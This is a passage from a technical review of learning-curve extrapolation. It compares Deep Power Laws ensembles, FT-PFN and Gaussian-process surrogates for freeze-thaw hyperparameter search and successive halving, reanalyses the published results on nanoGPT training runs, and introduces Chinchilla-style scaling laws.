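The first term is the average noise the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. Deep Power Laws has only the second term, because a network trained on absolute error doesn't learn how noisy its targets are.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the first term. They trained five networks on squared error to predict the release years of songs, and used the spread of the five predictions as the variance. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values. If the errors were normally distributed, the predicted standard deviation was about a fifth of the correct value. Networks that predicted their own variance were well calibrated on the same data.

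Adding more networks didn't fix this. On a dataset of power plant output, five networks trained on squared error had a log-likelihood of −35.8, and ten had −22.0. A single network that predicted its own variance reached −2.8, with almost the same typical error. The gap was also large on most of the other datasets, but on one about ship propulsion, using only the spread between networks worked just as well. None of these datasets contained learning curves, so the effect may differ in size for them.

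Predicting the noise would not help if the formula is wrong. In the earlier example, a power law and an exponential both fit the three losses perfectly. Five power-law networks that fit these points well will all forecast a loss near 2.16 at x = 160. If the run follows the exponential and ends at 2.49, the mean forecast is too low by 0.33, which is 23 times the stated standard deviation of 0.014.

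Suppose each network also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The combined standard deviation rises to 0.052, and the actual loss is still more than six standard deviations away. The networks estimate the noise from the scatter of the observed points around the curve. Both formulas pass through those points, so the scatter contains no information about how far the curves separate later.

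The general relationship is a short identity. If the run ends at a loss of y, then

(1/K) Σ (f_i − y)² = σ² + (μ − y)²

The left side is the average squared error of the individual networks. In the example it is 0.1091, of which the ensemble's variance accounts for only 0.0002. Using fifty networks would give a steadier estimate of σ² but would not change the other term. More data before the cutoff can make the stated range more misleading, because it brings the five sets of constants closer together and narrows the range around the same wrong forecast. The weighted sum of eleven formulas covers part of this error because its sampled curves can have different tails.

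An error shared by all the forecasts does less damage in a search than in a single long forecast. If every forecast is too low by about the same amount, the search still ranks the runs correctly. A bad choice also wastes only one epoch, after which the new loss is used to correct the forecast. A laboratory that commits to a run ten times longer than any it has seen can't correct its forecast this way until it has spent the money.

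### The forecasting test

Kadra and colleagues tested the forecasts on LCBench, which contains the training curves of 2,000 simple networks on each of 35 datasets. The networks differ in seven settings, and each curve covers about 50 epochs. Every forecaster predicted the final results from the first part of the curves. The researchers varied the fraction of the curve provided and scored the forecasts by the rank correlation between predicted and actual final results.

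Three of the forecasters fitted each curve separately: a power law with three constants, a plain neural network with 288 constants, and a Gaussian process. Two others fitted all curves together and also received the settings: Deep Power Laws and a plain network that predicted the result directly. This test used a single Deep Power Laws network rather than the ensemble of five, so it did not evaluate the method's uncertainty estimates.

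The separate power laws ranked the runs better than the separate neural networks did, despite having about a hundredth as many constants, which suggests that the formula helps. Deep Power Laws ranked them better still, which suggests that sharing information across runs also helps. Kadra and colleagues show the correlations only in a graph, and conclude that the power-law assumption improves forecasts. In a second graph, the forecasts' relative errors are small and fall as more of the curve becomes available.

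The generic forecasters were weak baselines at long horizons. Nothing makes a plain network level off beyond the last observed epoch, and a Gaussian process with a standard covariance function drifts back toward its average value. The comparison also left out other formulas with an asymptote and the last-value baseline, which beat MMF at picking the better of two algorithms in Kielhöfer's tests on sample-size curves. The test therefore supports using a formula that flattens, but it can't show that a power law is the right one.

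### Searches on 59 tasks

The main experiment measured how quickly the full method, with five networks, finds good settings. It covered 59 tasks: the 35 datasets of LCBench, 12 text-classification tasks from Taskset and 12 tasks from PD1, a collection of larger image, text and protein models. Each search could use as many training steps as 20 full runs, and Kadra and colleagues repeated it ten times per task. To average over tasks, they divided the regret on each task by the difference in performance between the best and worst settings.

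They compared Deep Power Laws with seven other methods:

- random search, which trains randomly chosen settings to the end
- Hyperband and ASHA, which start many random runs and drop the worst in stages
- BOHB, DEHB and SMAC, which also drop runs in stages but use earlier results to choose new settings
- BOCA, which uses a Gaussian process to choose both the settings and the length of the next run

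Kadra and colleagues ranked the methods halfway through the budget and at the end, for six comparisons over the three collections. Deep Power Laws ranked first in five, four times by a statistically significant margin. It ranked second on PD1 halfway through the budget. On some PD1 tasks it had no advantage because most settings gave nearly the best result, so even random search soon found a good one.

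Part of the gain came from runs that start badly. Strongly regularized networks, for example, often learn slowly at first but end up ahead. A method that looks only at current results tends to drop such runs. Deep Power Laws continued more of the runs that were in the bottom two-thirds early on and in the top third later.

Fitting the five networks takes time, but the method kept its advantage when that time was included. This check covers only two of the three collections, because Taskset has no timings. In searches over small language models, the method's own calculations took 10% of the total time per step for the largest model after more than 120 hours, and 20% for the smallest after about 40 hours.

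In that experiment, the group tuned the learning-rate schedule of small models similar to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and transferred the best settings to a version with 30 million parameters. In most cases these were also the best settings for the larger model. Searching with the smallest model took 3.6 hours, while training the largest one once took 21.5 hours. The test was modest, with only 12 combinations of settings to choose from. In a search with live training on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 combinations and a budget of three full runs, Deep Power Laws again found good settings faster than random search, BOHB and SMAC.

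Some of this success may come from moving the budget between runs one epoch at a time rather than from the power law, since none of the seven rivals was another freeze-thaw method. Kadra and colleagues wanted to include LCNet, an earlier method in which a Bayesian neural network predicts the constants of several formulas, but dropped it because they couldn't get stable results.

### Shifted and broken power laws

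Some training curves are not power laws, for instance because the loss rises again late in the run. Kadra and colleagues therefore repeated the LCBench searches with three more flexible formulas in place of the simple power law. The results were:

| Formula | Search result on LCBench |
|---|---|
| Simple power law, a x^(−b) + c | best |
| Broken power law with one change of exponent | clearly ahead of all seven rivals |
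| Shifted power law, using x + s in place of x | slightly ahead of all seven rivals |
| Shifted and scaled, using mx + s in place of x | behind at least one rival |

The last two rows suggest that the ranking has little to do with the shape of the curves. Taking the factor m out of the bracket gives

a(mx + s)^(−b) + c = a m^(−b) (x + s/m)^(−b) + c

For positive m, this is a shifted power law with different constants, so the two versions describe the same curves. The noticeably worse results of one version must therefore come from how well the networks train. Kadra and colleagues found the flexible formulas harder to optimize. During training, x + s can become negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value. The broken power law can lead to a division by zero.

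The simple power law is a shifted power law with s = 0, so with perfect training the shifted version would fit the observed points at least as well. In *LCDB 1.0*, which fitted each sample-size curve separately, the shifted version gave better forecasts at every cutoff. The appendix is therefore evidence that a simpler formula is easier for a network to learn, not that training curves have no shift.

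The group also tried replacing each loss with the lowest loss so far, which turns a late rise into a flat stretch that a power law can approximate. This made little difference to the searches. They conclude that most learning curves are power laws, but their experiments can't establish that because they didn't try an exponential or MMF. Schram and colleagues later used both of these functions in the same five-network design, with model size as the setting.

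### Tests of the stated uncertainty

Kadra and colleagues found that the ensemble's uncertainty was "suboptimal" compared with that of a Gaussian process, and they planned to combine power laws with Gaussian processes. A year later, for *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024) reimplemented Deep Power Laws from its public code and measured it against two other surrogates for freeze-thaw searches.

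One was DyHPO, a Gaussian process that uses a neural network to measure how similar two runs are. The other was their own FT-PFN, which works like LC-PFN but receives all the unfinished runs and their settings at once. It was trained on two million simulated sets of curves. These curves mix a power law, a Weibull curve, MMF and a logarithmic formula, and they can stagnate or get worse partway through.

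The test gave each surrogate a set of partial curves from real runs and asked for results at later epochs. Some sets contained a few long curves and others many short ones. The values in this table are medians over tasks, for sets with 400 and 1,800 observed points in total:

| Points | Surrogate | LCBench: log-likelihood | squared error | PD1: log-likelihood | squared error | Taskset: log-likelihood | squared error |
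|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Deep Power Laws | −14.6 | 0.007 | −13.4 | 0.043 | −26.0 | 0.005 |
| 400 | DyHPO | −0.5 | 0.042 | −0.6 | 0.104 | −0.5 | 0.009 |
| 400 | FT-PFN | 1.9 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.030 | 2.9 | 0.004 |
| 1,800 | Deep Power Laws | −9.2 | 0.007 | −9.3 | 0.035 | −13.7 | 0.004 |
| 1,800 | DyHPO | −0.4 | 0.009 | −0.4 | 0.058 | −0.4 | 0.008 |
| 1,800 | FT-PFN | 2.2 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 0.022 | 3.1 | 0.004 |

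Deep Power Laws made more accurate point forecasts than DyHPO throughout, and on Taskset its forecasts were about as accurate as FT-PFN's. But its log-likelihoods were by far the worst, which means it was often very confident and wrong. Its log-likelihood was lowest on Taskset, even though its squared error was smallest there.

By a rough calculation, the stated ranges on LCBench were about a sixth as wide as they should have been. The squared error of 0.007 corresponds to a typical error of 0.084, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the forecasts had the same standard deviation, a log-likelihood of −14.6 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.014. Widening it to 0.084 would raise the log-likelihood to about 1.1 without changing any point forecast. These numbers are approximate, because the real widths varied from forecast to forecast and the table gives medians, but they suggest that nearly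 all of the gap to FT-PFN comes from overconfidence.

Rakotoarison and colleagues suspect two causes, an ensemble of only five networks and the strong assumption of a power law. The small ensemble can explain only a small part. Suppose the actual result were drawn from the same normal distribution as the five networks' forecasts. A 90% interval calculated from the five forecasts would then contain it about 75% of the time, because five values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The average log-likelihood would be about 0.75 lower than with the correct distribution. The gap in log-likelihood between Deep Power Laws and FT-PFN on LCBench is more than 16 at 400 points, so most of it must come from the errors that the networks share and the noise they don't predict.

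The same experiment gives some evidence on whether knowing the settings helps. On LCBench at 1,800 points, a version of FT-PFN that received only the partial curves had a squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.003 when the settings were included. On PD1, it was slightly more accurate without the settings, at 0.019 compared with 0.022.

Lin, Ament and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Gaussian Processes for Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Structure*, repeated the LCBench test with a simple Gaussian process. Its covariance function makes two results vary together if their runs have similar settings and their epochs are close on a logarithmic scale. The model has no built-in curve shape and only 10 adjustable constants, compared with FT-PFN's 14.7 million. Its squared error was no higher than that of the other methods, and its log-likelihood was only slightly worse than FT-PFN's.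 Lin and colleagues left Deep Power Laws out of their graph of log-likelihoods because its values were "not competitive enough". They took those values from the earlier study and did not measure Deep Power Laws again, but their results support the view that a Gaussian process gives more realistic uncertainty.

Methods with poor uncertainty estimates still searched well. In searches that Rakotoarison and colleagues ran with a budget of 1,000 steps, all three freeze-thaw methods did better than Hyperband, ASHA and random search. The method based on FT-PFN beat Deep Power Laws on LCBench and Taskset and was about level with it on PD1. FT-PFN was also much faster, taking 1.7 seconds to produce forecasts from 1,800 observed points, compared with 73 seconds for Deep Power Laws.

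Better uncertainty estimates did not guarantee better searches either. When the group combined FT-PFN with the rule that Deep Power Laws uses, expected improvement at the last epoch, the searches failed on LCBench and PD1. The group attributes this to FT-PFN's wide forecasts, which accurately reflect its uncertainty. They give the most uncertain runs a high expected improvement, so a short search uses its whole budget exploring them. Deep Power Laws did well with this rule on LCBench, so its overconfidence may have helped by keeping the search on the runs that already looked good.

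The group therefore used a different rule for FT-PFN. At each step, the rule draws a random horizon and a random target slightly above the best result so far, then continues the run most likely to exceed the target by that horizon. The rule also improved searches with Deep Power Laws, but FT-PFN still did better when both methods used it.

Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, also trained a network on simulated curves, with less than a tenth of FT-PFN's parameters. Their curves include larger outliers and runs that collapse and sometimes recover. Searches using this network were about as good as those using FT-PFN on LCBench, PD1 and Taskset. Fredsgaard and colleagues did not compare their method with Deep Power Laws.

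Anyone who wants to keep a simple formula can instead correct the width of its intervals. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with the same problem in formulas that predict loss from model size and data. Researchers often get an interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the observed results and using the spread of the forecasts. The paper warns that this interval is too narrow because it shows how much the fit varies, not how far a new result may lie from it.

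It recommends conformal prediction, which sets the width of a forecast's interval from past errors. The forecaster holds back some results, forecasts them, records the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses, and sorts these differences. The limits of a 90% interval come from the differences that leave out about 10% of cases. If the formula is wrong, the errors are larger and the interval is wider. All the formulas fitted poorly on models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their intervals were wider there than on data from Chinchilla, a study of language-model scaling.

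The intervals are valid only if the new error resembles the recorded ones, so the held-back results must lie in the direction of the extrapolation. For a training curve, this means recording errors at about the same multiple of the cutoff as the forecast. Errors measured one epoch past the cutoff would be a poor guide to the error of a forecast at ten times the cutoff.

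## The three formulas compared on 90 language-model training runs

Kadra and colleagues did not compare their power-law ensemble with one that had an exponential tail. Schram and colleagues made that comparison on language models, building one ensemble each for the power law, the exponential and MMF. They used the forecasts to decide which of several partly trained models should receive more computing time, and scored each formula by the loss those decisions led to, not by the error of its forecasts.

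### The curves

The data are the training curves of 90 models built with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training models like GPT-2. The models have 8 to 48 layers and up to 1.5 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve. The validation loss starts near 10.9, and the best model ends at about 2.6.

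The curves plot loss against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. It is measured here in petaFLOPs, each equal to 10^15 operations. With 100 petaFLOPs, a 150-million-parameter model can process about 111 million tokens, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 11 million.

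Schram and colleagues logged the loss at every step, which made the curves noisy. They smoothed each curve by fitting a cubic to a sliding window of 11 points, rescaled compute and loss to run from 0 to 1, and gave the forecasters 20 points per curve. Because all 90 curves already existed, they could replay the same decisions many times, revealing each curve only as far as the budget would have allowed.

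### Successive halving

Each replay divided a compute budget of 10^4 or 10^5 petaFLOPs among 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen models. The aim was to get the loss of any one model as low as possible. The simplest plan is to give every model an equal share. Successive halving trains all the models equally for a small amount, drops the half with the higher losses, and trains the rest further, repeating this until one model is left.

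Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the algorithm from earlier work by Karnin and others and applied it to training runs. Every round gets the same share of the budget. For 20 models and 10^4 petaFLOPs there are five rounds of 2,000 petaFLOPs each:

| Round | Models | Compute per model | Total per model so far | Final total as a multiple |
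|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 300 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 400 | 700 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 3,700 | 1 |

The last model ends up with 3,700 petaFLOPs, compared with 500 under equal shares. But the first cut comes very early, when a model with 1.5 billion parameters has made about 21 of the 715 updates in its learning-rate warm-up.

### Why halving favors small models

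Plain halving ranks the models by their current loss. Jamieson and Talwalkar give a condition that guarantees this ranking matches the final one. Suppose two models would end at losses ν₁ < ν₂, and from some point on each stays within γ of its final loss. If γ is less than half the gap, (ν₂ − ν₁)/2, the model with the lower loss at that point will also have the lower final loss.

The condition helps little in practice because nobody knows γ in advance. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without an assumption about how fast losses settle, one can never rule out that a run that is doing poorly will end up best. Fitting a formula supplies such an assumption.

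Models of different sizes are a hard case. A small model learns quickly per unit of compute and flattens early, while a large one starts slowly and ends lower. Suppose x counts hundreds of petaFLOPs, a small model follows 3.2 + 0.5x^(−0.5) and a large one follows 2.8 + 2x^(−0.5). At the four cuts in the table their losses would be:

| x | 1 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 37 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.70 | 3.49 | 3.39 | 3.32 | 3.28 |
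| Large model | 4.80 | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.29 | 3.13 |

The large model is behind at the first three cuts and will probably be eliminated before x = 14, when it would take the lead. Jamieson and Talwalkar's condition would hold only from x = 100, long after the budget runs out.

Yan and colleagues found the same dependence on crossings in sample-size curves. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best learner from a group whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often among learners whose curves cross frequently.

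A surrogate can correct the bias by forecasting, after each round, the loss that every remaining model would reach if it survived to the end. Halving then keeps the half with the lowest forecasts. In the example, a correct forecast at x = 1 would put the large model ahead by 0.15, but that forecast has to reach 37 times the cutoff. Later forecasts get steadily easier.

### Four surrogates

Three of the surrogates follow the design of Deep Power Laws, and each is an ensemble of five networks. Each network takes a model's size and returns the constants of one formula, so all the curves are fitted together. The ensembles differ only in whether that formula is the power law, the exponential or MMF.

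The fourth is a Gaussian process that treats each curve as a separate but related task, a design called a linear model of coregionalization. It isn't told how large the models are. Instead it estimates from the curves how strongly each pair of them falls together. Leaving out noise, the covariance between curve i at compute x and a different curve j at compute x′ is

s_ij (β/(x + x′ + β))^α

The constants s_ij link the curves, and Schram and colleagues force the links to be positive. Each curve also has its own constant level. So when a small model's curve bends and flattens, the process can predict a similar bend in a larger model's curve before it appears, without assuming that both curves will flatten at the same loss.

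In each round, halving used only the forecast losses, not the disagreement among the five networks, which Deep Power Laws uses to decide which run to continue.

If x is the logarithm of compute C, then exp(−bx) equals C^(−b), and the "exponential" formula is a power law in compute. Schram and colleagues used logarithms of compute and loss in their experiments on artificial curves. For the nanoGPT curves, they describe the rescaling but mention no logarithm, so the formulas' names are probably accurate there.

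### The published gains

The main table reports how far each surrogate lowered the final loss relative to plain halving. These are the mean relative improvements, in percent, from 100 replays per row:

| Models | Budget (petaFLOPs) | Gaussian process | Power law | Exponential | MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^4 | 2.58 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 10^5 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 10^4 | 2.42 | 2.16 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
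| 10 | 10^5 | 2.82 | 1.56 | 1.91 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 10^4 | 2.84 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 10^5 | 2.24 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.37 |

Every number is positive, and the three formulas look about equally good. With 5 models and the smaller budget, the exponential did worse than plain halving in 76 of the 100 replays, although it seems to be the best of the three formulas there by a clear margin.

The table can't show this because its improvement figure is a mean over only the replays in which the surrogate won. A surrogate that wins rarely but by a good margin therefore looks excellent. A table in the appendix gives the mean degradation over the replays in which the surrogate lost.

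The appendix also gives the number of wins and ties, which is enough to put the two halves back together. With 20 models and 10^4 petaFLOPs, the exponential won 14 replays by 1.35% on average, tied 2 and lost 84 by 0.98%. The net effect is

0.14 × 1.35% − 0.84 × 0.98% ≈ −0.63%

That would raise halving's mean loss from 3.30 to about 3.32, close to the printed mean of 3.33. The same calculation reproduces all 24 mean losses in the appendix to within about 0.01, so this reading of the main table is almost certainly right.

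### Wins, losses and mean loss

The mean final loss over all 100 replays is a fairer basis for comparison. The brackets show how many replays each surrogate won and lost against plain halving, and the rest were ties:

| Models | Budget | Plain halving | Gaussian process | Power law | Exponential | MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^4 | 3.17 | 3.14 (46–22) | 3.19 (30–62) | 3.19 (21–76) | 3.20 (20–75) |
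| 5 | 10^5 | 2.97 | 2.91 (82–4) | 2.91 (85–9) | 2.92 (80–13) | 2.92 (80–14) |
| 10 | 10^4 | 3.23 | 3.19 (62–18) | 3.20 (60–28) | 3.27 (15–80) | 3.23 (39–53) |
| 10 | 10^5 | 3.00 | 2.94 (75–11) | 2.97 (69–26) | 2.95 (89–8) | 2.97 (79–19) |
| 20 | 10^4 | 3.30 | 3.23 (78–7) | 3.25 (88–8) | 3.33 (14–84) | 3.28 (60–33) |
| 20 | 10^5 | 3.03 | 2.99 (61–18) | 3.01 (68–16) | 3.06 (4–90) | 3.01 (72–25) |

The Gaussian process had the lowest mean loss in every row, though it tied with the power law in one. Among the three formulas, the power law had the lowest mean loss or tied for it in five rows, and MMF's was never more than 0.03 higher than the power law's. The exponential did worse than plain halving in four rows, but with 10 models and the larger budget it won 89 times, more than any other surrogate.

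With 20 models and the smaller budget, the power law beat halving in 88 replays, while the Gaussian process beat halving in only 78. The Gaussian process still had the lower mean loss because it won by more and lost by less.

The exponential won 80 replays when each model had received 6,667 petaFLOPs of training before the first cut and 89 when each had received 2,500, but only 4 to 21 when each had received 1,000 or less. One would expect an exponential fitted to a short, steep stretch to flatten too soon, but it must also have got the order of the model sizes wrong. If its forecasts had all just stayed near the current loss, it would mostly have kept the same models as plain halving and tied with it. In the four rows with 1,000 petaFLOPs or less, it tied only 2 to 6 times. The published results don't show how it got the order wrong.

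The two budgets also seem to involve different models. Training every model in a set to the end would have taken about 38,000 to 40,000 petaFLOPs per model at the smaller budget and 70,000 to 82,000 at the larger one. Since all the models saw the same 10 billion tokens, the sets at the larger budget must have contained models about twice as big. That makes sense, because a small model would run out of text before using all the compute given to the last remaining model. The difference between the rows for 10^4 and 10^5 is therefore not purely an effect of more compute.

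The forecasts also matter more in some rows than in others. With 20 models and the smaller budget, equal shares gave a loss 11.5% higher than plain halving, so most of the gain came from halving itself. With 5 models and the larger budget, equal shares gave a loss only 0.7% higher than halving, so the surrogates' improvement of 2% or more was the larger effect.

### Two large failures

The worst replays were far worse than the averages suggest. With 5 models and 10^4 petaFLOPs, the power-law ensemble once ended with a loss 42.6% higher than plain halving's. With 10 models and 10^5 petaFLOPs, MMF once ended with a loss 45.8% higher. If halving had reached its usual loss in those replays, the surrogates would have finished with losses of about 4.5 and 4.4. No other ensemble result was more than 9% worse than halving's, and the Gaussian process was never more than 7.6% worse.

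These look like isolated events. The final losses in the two affected cells have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.16, compared with near 0.05 in most other cells, and one such replay in a hundred is enough to produce that spread. Removing it would lower each mean by only about 0.01, which would hardly affect the order of the formulas.

Schram and colleagues don't explain either failure. The MMF failure is odd because the last survivor in that setting receives 45,000 petaFLOPs, while equal shares give each model only 10,000 and were at worst 2.7% behind plain halving. Picking the wrong model therefore hardly seems enough to produce a loss of 4.4, and it is more likely that the fit or the replay broke down. Either way, someone who runs the procedure once on a real budget would want to check for absurd constants before acting on a forecast.

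### Why the ensembles did worse

Schram and colleagues attribute the ensembles' lag behind the Gaussian process to the shortage of curves. A network has to learn how a formula's constants depend on model size from only 5 to 20 sizes. With 5 models, it has 100 points for fitting about 17,000 weights, if its layers are as wide as in Deep Power Laws. The curves also differ a lot in shape. Some have flattened at a high loss, others at a low one, and some haven't flattened. The group thinks ensembles might overtake the Gaussian process in larger experiments.

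The results only partly support this explanation. At the smaller budget, the power law's wins rise from 30 to 60 to 88 as the number of models grows from 5 to 20, and MMF's rise from 20 to 39 to 60. The Gaussian process's wins also rise, from 46 to 78, perhaps only because plain halving has more chances to make mistakes with a larger set. At the larger budget, the wins of both ensembles fall slightly as models are added. The exponential shows no benefit from more curves at either budget.

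If the networks have too little data, the comparison is also weaker evidence about the formulas. An ensemble can do badly because its formula has the wrong tail or because its networks failed to learn the constants, and a count of wins doesn't show which. In the searches of Kadra and colleagues, the shifted power law did worse than the simple one mainly because it was harder to train. The exponential may have had a similar problem here.

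### A power-law tail under another name

The Gaussian process uses a covariance function that decays as a power law, the gamma mixture of exponentials from Swersky and colleagues. Schram and colleagues call it an exponential decay kernel, but that name is no reason to count the Gaussian process as evidence for the exponential. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) also describes the function as encoding exponential decay, although the formula it gives contains no exponential.

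The forecasts inherit the power-law tail. A Gaussian process's mean forecast is a weighted sum of the covariances between the new point and the observed ones. For curve i it has the form

m_i + Σ_k w_k (β/(x + x_k + β))^α

Here the x_k are the compute values of the observed points on all the curves, the weights w_k depend on the observed losses, and m_i is the curve's own level. Once x is much larger than β and every x_k, each term is close to (β/x)^α. The gap between the forecast and m_i therefore shrinks as x^(−α), or faster if the weights sum to zero.

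The kernel and an ordinary exponential differ greatly on a compute axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the average decay rate is 10. At x = 1, an exponential with that rate has fallen to 0.005% of its starting value, while the kernel has fallen to 9%.

The best surrogate and the two better formulas all have power-law tails, while the exponential, which levels off faster, did worst overall. This fits the idea that the loss of these models keeps falling slowly late in training. The evidence is modest because there were problems training the networks and all 600 replays drew on the same 90 curves from one family of models.

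### The confidence bounds

Schram and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian process's forecasts and their variance were useful for estimating a scaling law. They used artificial curves for 20 model sizes, calculated from a published formula for loss in terms of parameters and tokens, so the true scaling law was known. After successive halving used up the budget, the Gaussian process extended the unfinished curves. They then fitted one scaling law to the mean forecasts, one to the upper confidence bounds and one to the lower bounds.

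They measured each law's error as the area between it and the true law over the range of compute they cared about. The averages over ten replays were:

| Budget (petaFLOPs) | Observed curves only | Mean forecast | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 5.84 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10^4 | 3.88 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 10^5 | 2.17 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Extending the curves removed at least nine-tenths of the error. Schram and colleagues describe the bounds as a range in which the true law is likely to lie, but the table shows only how far each bound was from the true law, not how often the law fell between them, so it doesn't test their calibration. Ten replays would be too few for that test anyway. If the bounds had only a 70% chance of containing the true law in each replay, there would still be about a 15% chance that they contained it in at least nine of the ten.

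The curves were also easy because they had no noise and, within each of them, the loss above its asymptote fell as the same power of compute. This suits a method that uses the shape of one curve to complete another. In other tests on artificial curves without noise, the Gaussian process beat plain halving in 203 of 900 replays, tied in 687 and lost in 10. On the real nanoGPT curves, it lost in 80 of 600.

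The experiment used only the Gaussian process. Nobody measured the calibration of the three ensembles on the nanoGPT curves, so the results don't show whether five networks that agree on a model's final loss are likely to be right. The best available guide is Rakotoarison and colleagues' finding that Deep Power Laws was overconfident.

### The scaling laws from the pruned runs

The work's broader aim was to estimate a scaling law with less compute. Successive halving leaves a set of partial curves, and the lowest loss any of them reaches at each level of compute forms a frontier. Schram and colleagues fitted a pure power law to this frontier and compared the result with two references, one based on all 90 complete curves and one on the complete curves of the models in that replay.

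Plain halving and the Gaussian process produced about equally accurate scaling laws. Across six settings, each compared with two references, plain halving came closer six times, the Gaussian process came closer five times, and they tied once. The Gaussian process found a lower final loss in all six settings, but choosing better models did not make the scaling law more accurate. This comparison excludes the ensembles.

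The reported saving of up to 98.7% compares the budget of 10^4 petaFLOPs with the 7.7 × 10^5 needed to train all 20 models to the end, so any other way of using the same budget would save just as much. The more important finding is that the fitted law stayed close to the references on so little compute. Without a result for equal shares of the budget, it isn't clear how much of that is due to halving.

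### Good decisions from poor forecasts

A surrogate in this experiment only has to keep the right half of the models, so an error shared by all its forecasts does no harm. Errors that differ between models matter only if they cause the eventual winner to be discarded. But the nanoGPT curves lie close together, and a forecast error of 0.02 can swap two nearly equal models. Such a swap counts as a defeat even though it hardly raises the loss. In the exponential's 84 defeats with 20 models, the loss was higher by 1% on average, about 0.03.

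Deciding well which runs to stop may not require a forecast. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of stopping poor runs among fully connected networks on 17 tasks. Each search tried 200 networks and then trained the best three to the end. One method fitted MMF to each curve and stopped a run if it would probably finish behind the current best. Others used LC-PFN or a version of successive halving. The baseline trained every network for a fixed number of epochs, often one, and chose among them using only those results.

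The baseline, stopping after one epoch, was almost never beaten on both final accuracy and training time. MMF used about a tenth of the epochs that full training needed, and if its accuracy and epoch count had been compared only with those of full training, it would have looked like an excellent forecaster. But on several tasks the baseline used half as many epochs as MMF, with little or no loss of accuracy. Requiring 95% rather than 50% certainty before dropping a run also made little difference. Egele and colleagues suspect that the extrapolations express too little uncertainty.

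Those networks all trained for the same number of passes through the data, so the early order was usually a good guide to the final one. Schram and colleagues gave models of very different sizes equal compute, which biases the early order against the large models and makes forecasts more useful. The surrogates' wins show that they captured some information about which curves would cross, but not how far off the predicted losses were.

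Finding that out requires scoring the predictions themselves. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a related problem, choosing which small runs to pay for before fitting a scaling law. Their method keeps several sets of constants that fit the results so far, and looks for the next run that would most reduce the uncertainty of predictions at large scale, relative to its cost. That uncertainty includes the disagreement between the sets. The researchers then tested the fitted law on expensive runs held back from the fit. On a benchmark of 65 scaling laws, the method often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the available runs while using about 10% of their total cost.

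That design can reveal when a law ranks the large runs correctly but predicts their losses wrongly. Schram and colleagues could have run a similar check, because all 90 curves were complete. They could have compared the forecasts made at each cut with the losses the models later reached, including the models that halving dropped. Without those errors, the results support the power law and MMF over the exponential for dividing a small budget among these models, but they don't show which of the three would best predict the loss of a single longer run.

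## Published scaling laws tested on scales left out of the fit

Some researchers have tested scaling laws by fitting them to smaller or shorter runs and comparing their predictions with the measured losses of larger or longer ones.

### From many runs to one curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who developed the language model Chinchilla at DeepMind, proposed the two-part law given earlier for N parameters and D training tokens:

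L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

With N fixed, it is a power law in D with exponent β and asymptote E + A/N^α, but other routes through the same law give other curves. If D is fixed and the model grows, the exponent is α and the asymptote is E + B/D^β. If compute C grows in proportion to ND, and someone always divides it between N and D in the best way, the result is

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

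The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which make the exponent in compute only 0.15. Halving the excess loss takes about 12 times as much data for a model of fixed size, but about 90 times as much compute when model and data grow together. The two excess losses are also measured from different asymptotes. An exponent estimated from one kind of curve therefore can't be applied to another, even when a single law describes both.

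Each point in the Chinchilla data comes from the end of a complete run, after the learning rate has come down, so the curve in D also differs slightly from a training curve. A longer run that passes the same token count while its learning rate is still high will usually have a higher loss at that count.

### Four formulas scored on the second half of the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues chose their constants by how well the law fitted the runs they had. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge constants by extrapolation error instead. Their example is an image model trained on up to 500 million examples. Power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all fitted its error rate almost equally well once the other constants were refitted. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast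 for 1 to 2 billion examples. Halving the excess error takes about 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24 and about 6 times as much with 0.40.

They compared four formulas, which they call M1 to M4:

| Name | Formula | Value at x = 0 | With unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | a x^(−b) | infinite | 0 |
| M2 | a x^(−b) + c | infinite | c |
| M3 | a (1/x + g)^b | infinite | a g^b |
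| M4 | (loss − c)/(a − loss)^α = b x^(−d) | a | c |

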